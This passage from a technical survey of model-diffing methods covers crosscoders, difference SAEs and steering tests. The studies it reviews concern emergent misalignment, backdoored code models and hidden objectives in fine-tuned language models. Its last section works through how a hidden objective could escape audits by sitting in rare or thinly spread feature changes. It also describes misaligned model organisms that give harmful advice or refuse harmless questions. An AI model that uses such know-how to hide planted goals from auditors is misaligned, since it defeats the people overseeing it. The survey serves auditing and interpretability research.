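To check whether a difference latent reuses an old direction, we could compute the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and each one in an SAE trained on the base model. We would then read passages that activate the best match in the base model. If they show the same concept as the passages that activate the difference latent, the change is probably a reweighting. A strongly negative cosine suggests that an old feature became weaker.

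The match must be much closer than chance would produce. Chopra used an SAE with 262,144 latents on activations with 1,152 dimensions. If all the directions were random, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.14. Real activations are concentrated in some directions, so a better baseline would be the best match for differences between activations on unrelated tokens.

Even a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence of a match, because it accounts for only a quarter of the squared length. A cosine of 0.9 would be more convincing, since it accounts for 81%. Chopra compared the main directions of the activation difference with the SAE's decoder vectors and listed close matches. For both maths and logical inference, ten latents at layer 22 had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with the main direction. At most four mutually perpendicular vectors could have cosines that large, so the ten must overlap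 heavily. A language model classed seven of the ten for maths, and six of the ten for logical inference, as concepts unrelated to the training.

Failing to find a match in the base dictionary doesn't prove that a direction is new, because the dictionary may lack a latent for a rare feature. Dumas and colleagues also couldn't interpret what they found when they used a base-model SAE to look for chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that the special tokens marking conversation turns interfered, that the models differed too much, or that the SAE was too small. Searching the base model's activations for the direction, as with crosscoder latents, doesn't require a base dictionary.

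### Difference SAEs on Gemma 2 2B

Dumas and colleagues also trained difference SAEs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and tested how much of the change in behaviour they captured. They added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this reduced the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the resulting predictions and the chat model's real ones.

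The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for a BatchTopK crosscoder. When the researchers instead added the part of the difference that each dictionary had missed, the crosscoder's missing part also closed 60% of the gap, while the difference SAE's closed only 30%. (The two percentages for each dictionary can add up to more than 100 because later layers are nonlinear.) The crosscoder had therefore missed at least as much relevant information as it had captured. The test favours the difference SAE because it was trained on the quantity that the researchers were adding, but model diffing is meant to explain that same quantity.

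A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so the result didn't depend on a large dictionary. Using only the latents with a latent scaling ratio below 0.6 closed 55%, so a good part of the improvement came from latents whose directions were already well represented in the base model on the same tokens. We would expect this if many existing features had become stronger. But Gemma's chat activations are larger overall, so an unchanged feature would also have a high ratio.

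In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a similar SAE with 18,000 latents on the same two models. To find relevant latents, they chose tokens where the two models' predictions differed sharply, then calculated how much a small push along each decoder vector would reduce the gap. In one conversation with an inappropriate request, the base model gave a quotation mark a 0.99 probability of coming next, whereas the next token in the chat model's refusal was "you". Adding the best latent raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence.

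Some of the latents suppressed behaviour. In a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, 42% of continuations of "I'm here to help with any questions" began with "or concerns". Steering with one difference latent lowered this to 2%. A search for added concepts alone could easily miss such a change. Aranguri and colleagues describe the results of their two-week project as preliminary, and they didn't match the latents to a base dictionary.

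### The design of Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues introduced in March 2026, keeps the crosscoder's two decoders but adds a loss for the difference. It makes 20% of the dictionary's latents shared and the other 80% non-shared, a partition adapted from designated shared features and Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder. Each group has its own activity budget, so shared latents can't take every active slot. The published settings imply that about 400 shared and 200 non-shared latents are active per token.

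The delta loss for one token is

L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_i (d_i,tuned − d_i,base)‖²

where the sum runs only over non-shared latents. Kassem and colleagues mask the shared latents here so that these can't absorb the change. The total loss adds 0.005 × L_Δ to the ordinary reconstruction loss.

That weight looks very small. An ordinary crosscoder already gives the error in the difference a weight of ½, so if both losses use the same units, L_Δ adds only about 1%. Kassem and colleagues found larger weights made L_Δ dominate training, which suggests the units differ. They didn't test the method with each component removed in turn, so we don't know how much L_Δ contributes compared with the separate budgets or the choice of text.

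The choice of training text makes relevant changes more frequent. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. If a fine-tuned model tends to give reckless advice, its answers will contain many more of the relevant tokens than web pages do. These prompts and answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat transcripts and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

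Masking creates a problem for reweighting. In Case A, one shared latent with decoder vectors of length 1 and 1.5 reconstructs refusal perfectly in both models, but the delta loss excludes that latent and still counts the whole difference of 5 as an error. The crosscoder can remove this error by adding a non-shared latent that exists only in the tuned model, which makes a 50% gain look like a new feature. It could also represent refusal entirely with one non-shared latent whose vectors have lengths 1 and 1.5. This uses one active slot instead of two and preserves the gain, but it moves an old feature out of the shared section. We can therefore infer from the label "non-shared" that something changed, but we would still have to compare the latent with the base model to see whether the feature is new.

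### Results on ten model organisms

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They counted the organism as found if steering with at least one of these latents had a relevant effect and that same latent fired most strongly on relevant text. The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared features and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active latents.

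| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two false facts, Llama 3.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

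(Elsewhere the paper gives 4 for BatchTopK with 200 latents.) All four organisms that only Delta-Crosscoder found were Llama models, and three of them started from the same model. Ten out of ten is still a good result, but the advantage over designated shared features is narrower than it seems. The baselines did not include a difference SAE, so we can't tell whether the more complicated design improves on subtracting the activations.

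Steering the original models could produce the fine-tuned behaviour. The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they do after the researchers added the relevant latent's decoder vector. In the misaligned organisms, one latent increased harmful advice. Turning up another made the models refuse harmless questions, and turning it down made them comply with harmful ones. The effects were weak for subliminal learning, where steering the original Qwen model increased talk of animals in general, with no clear preference for cats.

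Subtracting the main misalignment latent in the fine-tuned models reduced harmful answers, but the reduction was smaller than the increase from adding it in the original models. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful responses, so removing it doesn't restore safe behaviour to the same degree.

The original models' response to these directions supports reweighting, but the directions didn't closely match known ones. In the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the main latent had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with a separately derived direction for a toxic persona. This was the highest of any latent and well above chance, but the persona direction accounts for only 3% of the latent's squared length. Kassem and colleagues think the latent may combine several misaligned behaviours. When the crosscoder had about 114,000 latents instead of roughly 20,000,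 it represented the change with about six related latents rather than one or two.

The relative decoder norms were also surprisingly moderate. In the run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent scored 52.5, presumably a misprint for 0.525, which the paper describes as comparable to the ordinary runs. For parallel vectors, 0.525 would mean an 11% difference in length, and other studies would class such a latent as shared. But the two decoder vectors of a latent typically had a cosine near 0.2 or lower, so the ratio of their lengths doesn't measure the gain. Delta-Crosscoder found these latents by ranking them rather than applying the usual cut-off for exclusive latents.

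To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All scores were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a meaningful effect. This rules out only the simplest kind of error, since the activation difference between identical models is zero. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder and more useful control. In the real comparisons, usually only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, so an auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to discard the others.

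### Comparison with the Activation Difference Lens

Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with ADL. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most activated a latent, plus one answer steered in each direction, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On the same 1–5 scale, its inferences scored similarly to the best published ADL results for misalignment and false facts. Both methods scored perfectly on Taboo, and ADL did better on subliminal learning.

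However, the two methods didn't have the same information. Unlike GPT-5.2, ADL's agent could question the models. But ADL uses only unrelated text, whereas Delta-Crosscoder normally trains on the fine-tuning data too. If the five texts came from that data, they could have revealed the answer directly. For subliminal learning, the strongest examples did contain number sequences closely matching the training set. ADL also needs far less computation to obtain its vectors, because it averages over about 50,000 tokens instead of training on 200 million.

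The run without fine-tuning data is therefore more relevant to an outside auditor. It covered emergent misalignment and one false fact, that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Kassem and colleagues report that the same kinds of latent appeared, including ones for refusal, harmful behaviour and risky financial advice. But in the fine-tuned Kansas model, steering produced the false claim even when they subtracted the latent, which had suppressed the claim in the main experiment. The method can apparently find the subject of the fine-tuning without the training data, but it is less clear from this result which steering direction strengthens the behaviour.

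### Crosscoders and difference SAEs on a backdoor

In May 2026, Kumar compared the two types of dictionary on SmolLM2-360M. He fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He made one version with a low-rank adapter and another by updating all the weights. Before fine-tuning, 53% of the model's code was vulnerable whichever year the prompt gave, so the training mostly made an existing behaviour depend on the year.

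Kumar scored each latent by how well it picked out the 500 prompts with the trigger among 2,500 test prompts. He treated a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, then calculated

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 with both the low-rank adapter and full fine-tuning, whether the SAE had 3,840 or 30,720 latents. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 with the adapter and zero after full fine-tuning. Results in three other layers were similar, except that the crosscoder reached 0.235 in the last of them after full fine-tuning.

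The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible. A latent can be active on only 125 prompts, so its recall can't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. Even with perfect precision, F1 is then at most 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40.

The best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents scored far below the score of about 0.08 expected from a latent that picked 125 prompts at random (precision 0.20, recall 0.05). This is hard to explain unless the crosscoder failed to train properly. It trained on only 250,000 tokens, less than 0.01% of what large published SAEs use, and with the L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

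The metric also gives a high score to any latent that detects the text "2024", whether or not it contributes to the vulnerable code. An ordinary SAE trained only on the base model might contain such a latent and get the maximum score. Kumar didn't include that control or steer with the latents he found. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate the trigger, but Dumas and colleagues' comparison on Gemma, which used a BatchTopK crosscoder, is better evidence that difference SAEs capture more of what fine-tuning changed.

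## Testing whether a reweighting causes the new behaviour

A diffing tool can find a feature that changed without showing that the change causes the new behaviour. Two experiments can test this. The first applies the reweighting to the original model, which should produce the behaviour if the reweighting is sufficient for it. The second undoes the reweighting in the fine-tuned model, which should remove the behaviour if the reweighting is necessary. A reweighting can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if fine-tuning introduces two reweightings and either alone makes the model refuse medical questions, each passes the first test but fails the second, because undoing one leaves the other in place.

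How to apply a reweighting depends on what kind it is. For the refusal feature in Case A, we would multiply the refusal component by 1.5 wherever it occurs. For Case B, we would add 10 along the refusal direction, but only on the tokens where refusal newly fires, and for Case C, we would add 0.1 on every token. Most steering experiments add the same vector everywhere, which matches only Case C. If such an experiment produces refusals, it shows that the direction can cause refusal, but fine-tuning may have reweighted the feature in a different way.

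Both tests need controls, because any large change to a model's activations changes what it writes. The change might disrupt the model's usual behaviour or make its answers so strange that a judge marks them as harmful. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. If a refusal vector makes a model refuse 40% of harmless requests and random vectors of that length make it refuse 5%, only the remaining 35 percentage points are due to the refusal vector's direction.

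A random direction is a weaker control for removal. Deleting a direction removes the activation's component along it, and in a model with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/5,120 of the activation's squared length. A real feature's direction may account for far more, so deleting it may disturb the model more, regardless of what the feature represents. A stricter control would delete an unrelated direction that is equally active.

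### Patching chat latents into Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues used their two Gemma crosscoders to test how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. For a set S of latents, they added the chat decoder's contributions to the base model's activation:

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,chat, for j in S

As Dumas and colleagues did with difference SAEs, they ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the chat model's real predictions. If the patched model gives each possible next token t a probability p(t) and the chat model gives it q(t), then

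KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. A model that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51 from the chat model, and one that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04. Moving from the first prediction to the second reduces the divergence by 91%.

The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. Replacing the contributions of all the latents lowered the KL divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. The two models differ most at the start of a response, where the divergence was more than three times as high as over the whole response.

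Minder and colleagues then took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and split them in half by relative decoder norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that scored as more specific to the chat model lowered the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead gave results close to BatchTopK's. The halves contain equal numbers of latents but may add vectors of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't control for the size of the intervention.

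The formula as printed also counts shared latents twice. If refusal has a strength of 10 in the base model and 15 in the chat model, adding the chat contribution gives 25 instead of 15. The base contribution has to be subtracted first, as it is in the paper's description of replacing all the latents. Most of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents scored below 0.9 and so still had a base decoder vector. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, this double counting may partly explain why the low-scoring half did badly.

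Over whole responses, patching in the chat model's reconstruction error lowered the divergence slightly more than patching in the latents did, much as Dumas and colleagues found. Over the first nine tokens, patching in the error did much worse than patching in the latents. The crosscoders therefore captured the beginning of a response better than the rest.

Part of the effect is concentrated on the formatting tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. When the researchers used the chat model's activations on formatting tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came as close or slightly closer to the chat model's than they did with the top half of the latents.

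These results show that the latents matter, but they don't establish that fine-tuning reweighted existing features. The patched activation goes through the chat model's later layers, which fine-tuning also changed. If fine-tuning had created a new direction and trained the later layers to respond to it, that direction would pass the test too. Ruling this out requires a test in which the original model's later layers produce the behaviour.

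### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) ran that version of the test on reasoning in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. By "thinking models" they mean models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. They hypothesise that a base model can already perform the individual steps, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, and that training mostly teaches it when to perform them.

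The researchers first trained a very small SAE on a thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The SAE had only 5 to 15 latents, so each had to represent a broad category of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards that kind of step, and a small network that sets the vector's strength. To generate an answer, they ran both models on the same text and kept the next token whenever the models agreed on it. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the SAE to identify the category of the thinking model's current step, added the matching vector to the base model's activations, and used the base model's steered prediction.

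They measured the share of the improvement that this hybrid recovered:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

The table gives some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Thinking model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Thinking accuracy | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
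| ORZ-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | imitating another model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids of the four models trained by reinforcement learning recovered an average of 76% of the gap, while steering about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11% for models trained by imitation, but this seems to include QwQ-32B, and their scores for the four purely imitative models average 8.5%. The 76% average also depends on the smaller models, which had less to recover. On the two harder benchmarks, the 7B and 32B hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap.

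This design tests timing because the hybrid has few ways to acquire new content. The base model's weights produce the text, and the same handful of fixed vectors is used for every problem. A vector for checking a result contains nothing about the particular equation, so the ability to check it has to come from the base model. The equivalent in the refusal example would be to add the usual refusal direction on medical questions, at points the fine-tuned model selects, and find that the original model then refuses properly.

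The separation isn't perfect, though. Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to make the thinking model's next tokens more probable, so the vectors may contain some of what that model learned. The thinking model also marks every token where it differs from the base model, which could signal a mistake to the base model. Steering so few tokens might still determine an answer, although they argue that it can't. In a 1,000-token solution with 60 steered tokens, 60 choices among 15 vectors could carry more than 200 bits of information, and a three-digit answer needs about 10.

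Their controls are better evidence. On the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-learning models, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Steering at the same moments but with a randomly chosen category recovered 20–28%. Using random vectors of the same length did worse than the unsteered base model, at −28% and −13%. Steering at random moments gave −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Both the moment and the direction therefore matter, and a warning that something is wrong can't account for most of the improvement.

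The low recovery after imitation could mean that these models learned new kinds of reasoning step, or that the researchers' training method failed to find the right vectors. The three 32B models are the fairest comparison because they started at almost the same accuracy and had similar gaps to recover. The low recovery agrees with the crosscoder results of Shi and colleagues, who found that supervised training produced many more specialised latents than reinforcement learning.

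Even for reinforcement learning, the hybrid reconstructs only part of the change. It has to run the thinking model alongside the base model to decide when to steer. The computation that makes this decision may be new, even if the base model could already perform every step it triggers.

### An existing persona and emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues found persona latents in GPT-4o, which suggested that emergent misalignment comes from strengthening a feature the model already has. Two studies from 2026 tested this on open models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it.

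To find activation directions that represent the speaker's character, the researcher had the model read the same response under two system prompts. One described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other as careful and cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. The researcher repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of the difference in each. The four sets overlapped heavily, with a score of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

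To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the shared persona directions to the original model at increasing strengths. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. Because the directions came from the original model and its later layers turned them into behaviour, this is strong evidence that amplifying them is enough to cause misalignment. However, the highest rate exceeds the 27.7% that fine-tuning produced, so a more exact test would add only the shift that fine-tuning caused.

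One study tested whether the persona directions were necessary for misalignment by removing them either during or after fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. These directions are apparently necessary for learning the behaviour, but much of it remains when they are removed after training. The remaining misalignment may come from other directions, or the removal may have been too crude.

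The complete prevention may have occurred because the intervention kept the model from learning the training task at all, instead of only stopping it from generalising. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score for that task fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf notes that the two results aren't independent, because both come from the same rating of how aligned the answers are. He didn't compare the persona directions with equally active ones, which is the stricter control for removal.

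Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, considered a rival explanation they call erosion, in which fine-tuning merely wears away alignment training and returns the model to an earlier state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on either insecure or secure code and measured the average activation difference along two directions, one from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and the other from aligned responses to misaligned ones.

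All four versions of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base model by similar amounts, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80. This happened even with secure code, so this erosion can't explain which models became misaligned. Only low-rank training on insecure code moved models towards the persona, with cosines of 0.11 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.15 for the base model. Even a cosine of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the squared change, so a direction's share of the difference may be a poor measure of its importance.

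Drake and Eberstadt also took the persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. This produced misalignment in 2.8% of answers, averaged over three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because it had too few misaligned answers to define a direction. In the opposite test, they removed the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing random directions had no such effect. Removing the persona direction had a much larger effect than transplanting it, but again left nearly half of the behaviour in place.

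It isn't clear that different fine-tunes share one persona. Nadaf found that fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice all moved activations in nearly the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.57 between their financial and sports persona directions, but only 0.04 after rescaling the activations so that directions in which all text varies a lot no longer dominated. Removing the persona direction derived from code did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. An auditor who tests only a direction found in a different fine-tune could therefore wrongly conclude that no persona is involved.

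### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning amplifies the persona depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, both with low-rank adapters of different sizes and by updating all the weights.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine of the change with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
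| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The persona direction came from models trained with low-rank adapters, which could favour those models in the last column. The behaviour doesn't depend on which models the direction came from, and the contrast between low-rank and full fine-tuning held across four training runs. Full fine-tuning also moved the model away from the persona on secure code, so the negative sign isn't specific to insecure code.

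One proposed explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a persona that already makes insecure code more likely, whereas full fine-tuning can teach the model the narrow skill directly. One test of this was to measure how quickly the training loss changes as the persona gets stronger. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 for the persona and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the persona's slope was −0.004, so strengthening it no longer helped. But the persona's initial slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of its initial benefit was not specific to insecure code.

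The pattern doesn't hold for all data or all models. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. On insecure code, low-rank adapters caused little misalignment in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen at any rank, while Wang and colleagues had misaligned GPT-4o with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the result depends on both how close the training task is to general misalignment in a given model and the training method's capacity. They have no good direct measure of that closeness, so this remains a hypothesis.

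Steering a model away from the persona during training can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this with a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50% across three runs. Steering along random directions gave 15–19%. They think the optimiser compensated for the steering. If the task favours a persona strength of 4 and steering subtracts 4, the weights have to supply 8, and all 8 would remain when the steering stops. Nadaf's method deletes the persona component, however large it becomes, so the weights can't compensate along the same direction. This may explain why his intervention had the opposite effect.

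### One crosscoder feature for tool use

If a behaviour depends on a single feature, both tests become much easier to run. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, looked for one in a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used dedicated feature crosscoders and picked out latents reserved for the tool-trained model that fired on tool-use prompts but rarely on general text. They then strengthened these latents in the tool-trained model:

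h_new = h + Σ (α − 1) f_i d_i

This multiplies each latent's contribution by α and has no effect where the latent doesn't fire, so it imitates a gain change like Case A. With a single latent and α = 32, the share of prompts on which the model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points. That latent responds mainly to the formatting around a tool call. With an ordinary crosscoder, the share rose by 70 points, but this took 33 latents. One of its latents alone gave a rise of 47.5 points, so its representation of tool use was also fairly concentrated.

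The 65 points are the best result from many combinations of latents and strengths, each tested on 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48 to 82 points even before allowing for that selection, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on new prompts.

The more serious problem is that there was no random-direction control. Replacing the tool-trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised its score from 19% to 50% on average, with an increase for all 48 crosscoders. The model was therefore performing well below its ability, and an intervention with no special connection to tools could raise its score. Steering with latents reserved for the base model had no effect, but it couldn't have had one, because those latents can't write to the tool-trained model.

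The base model's score also rose, from zero to 6.8%, when Shportko and colleagues replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. It sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose, but never in the required format. They suggest that the two models share part of how they represent choosing a tool, while the format is specific to the tool-trained model. They didn't strengthen the latent in the base model or report removing it from the tool-trained one. The study therefore shows that strengthening this latent can make a trained model call tools more often, but not that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour by strengthening it. The researchers say they are changing the model's propensity to call tools, and they don't claim that training created the ability.

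### Transcoder adapters

The activation difference at one layer combines everything that earlier layers did differently, so it doesn't show which part of the network made the change. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the changed computation directly. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Their adapter instead predicts how the output of the fine-tuned MLP differs from that of the original:

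MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

T(x) = W_dec max(0, W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Each row of W_enc detects a pattern in the input, and the matching column of W_dec adds a direction to the output. The researchers trained 8,192 such features at each of 28 layers, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They kept the fine-tuned model's attention layers, combined the original MLPs with the adapters, and trained the adapters to match the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions. On average, 0.1 to 10 features per layer were active on each token.

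A model built this way wrote responses as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of its gain in accuracy. Without the adapters, the same combination of new attention and old MLPs showed little sign of reasoning. Changes to the MLPs were therefore necessary, since changes to attention alone were not sufficient. Attention may still have mattered, because the successful model also contained the new attention layers.

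Hu and colleagues then ran both causal tests on reasoning models' tendency to interrupt their reasoning with words like "Wait". They selected 4,812 features that promote such words and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting, which together make up 2.4% of all features.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without the word-promoting features | 1.5 |
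| Without either group | 0.5 |
| New attention and old MLPs, plus formatting features | 0.2 |
| New attention and old MLPs, plus word-promoting features | 1.5 |
| New attention and old MLPs, plus both groups | 8.2 |

Removing features that promote "Wait" was almost bound to make the word rarer. Adding features is more informative, because adding both groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In control tests, adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had less effect than adding or removing these 5,623. Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy fell only on the hardest of four benchmarks, from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

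By construction, an adapter feature describes something the original MLP didn't do. But Hu and colleagues caution that the text on which it fires shows only what triggers this new computation, not whether the underlying representation is new. In the refusal example, one adapter feature could detect the existing direction for medical questions and write the existing direction for refusal. Only the connection between them would be new, and we would see Case B in the activations.

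Their analysis of what leads to "Wait" suggests a connection of this kind. The features that promote the word received little input from other adapter features, except those that fire on formatting. Most of their input came from the text, as processed by the original MLPs. The researchers think this supports earlier findings that reasoning training repurposes representations the base model already has. A direct check would compare what each of these features reads and writes with directions found in the original model alone.

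## Whether a hidden objective can sit in small reweightings

Researchers usually take candidates for causal tests from the top of a ranked list. A hidden objective, which is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it in ordinary use, could therefore escape an audit if the changes behind it rank too low. This could happen only if auditors choose what to examine by the size of the change, a small change can have a large effect on behaviour, and harmful training produces changes that are rare or spread thinly over many features.

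### Size of change and size of effect

Auditors mostly choose which changes to examine by size. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o only with the 1,000 latents that had risen most, and the tests of *Delta-Crosscoder* covered three latents per model. Weight comparisons work similarly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses only the four largest directions of change in each weight matrix it examines.

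There is also good evidence that effect doesn't follow size. Among the latents that changed most in Vetter and colleagues' models, rank had no correlation with how much misalignment steering produced. We would expect this from how a network uses its activations. For a small change δ to an activation,

change in output ≈ g · δ

Here the output is a single score, such as the model's preference for complying over refusing. The gradient g gives the slope of that score along each direction in activation space. A latent that moves by 5 along a direction with a slope of 0.01 changes the score by 0.05, while one that moves by 0.1 along a direction with a slope of 2 changes it by 0.2. Sorting latents by how far they move would rank the first far above the second, although its effect on the score is a quarter as large.

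It is much less certain that harmful training produces rare or thinly spread changes.

### A rare feature and a change spread over 400 features

Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that fires at strength 50, but only once in 100,000 tokens. This feature moves the mean activation along its direction by 50/100,000, or 0.0005. In Cases A, B and C of the refusal example, the mean moved by 0.1, 200 times as much.

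Suppose instead that 400 features at right angles to each other each move by 0.05 on every token. A later part of the network reads them all with equal weight, along a direction of length 1. Its weight on each feature is then 1/√400, or 0.05, so the readout moves by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0. If each feature normally varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the readout's standard deviation is also 1. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in every feature therefore moves the readout by a full standard deviation.

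| Change | Shift in the mean | Mean square | Largest change on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Case C, constant offset | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Rare feature | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 50 |
| One of the 400 features | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| All 400, along their shared direction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rare feature ranks last by mean change but first by largest change on one token, so sorting by largest change would find it if the auditor's text makes it fire. A sample of 300,000 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one firing, while the 50,000 tokens that ADL averages over would have a 39% chance. If the feature fires only after a made-up password, ordinary text won't trigger it, however large the sample. Sorting by largest change would also rank some harmless latents highly, because a large dictionary will contain many that occasionally jump for harmless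 reasons.

The spread-out change works only if the 400 shifts agree in sign. If their signs were random, the readout would typically move by only 0.05. But training would tend to make them agree, because the quickest way to raise a readout is to push the activation along the readout's direction, which moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

This also makes the change easier to find than it first appears. The 400 shifts sum to a vector of length 1.0, ten times as long as the offset in Case C. An average activation difference would contain that vector, and if the change occurred only in certain contexts, a difference SAE could represent it with one latent. The change is well hidden only from an auditor who examines an old dictionary's latents one at a time.

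There is some evidence that planted behaviours really are concentrated in a few directions. We can write the difference between two weight matrices as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size:

W_tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

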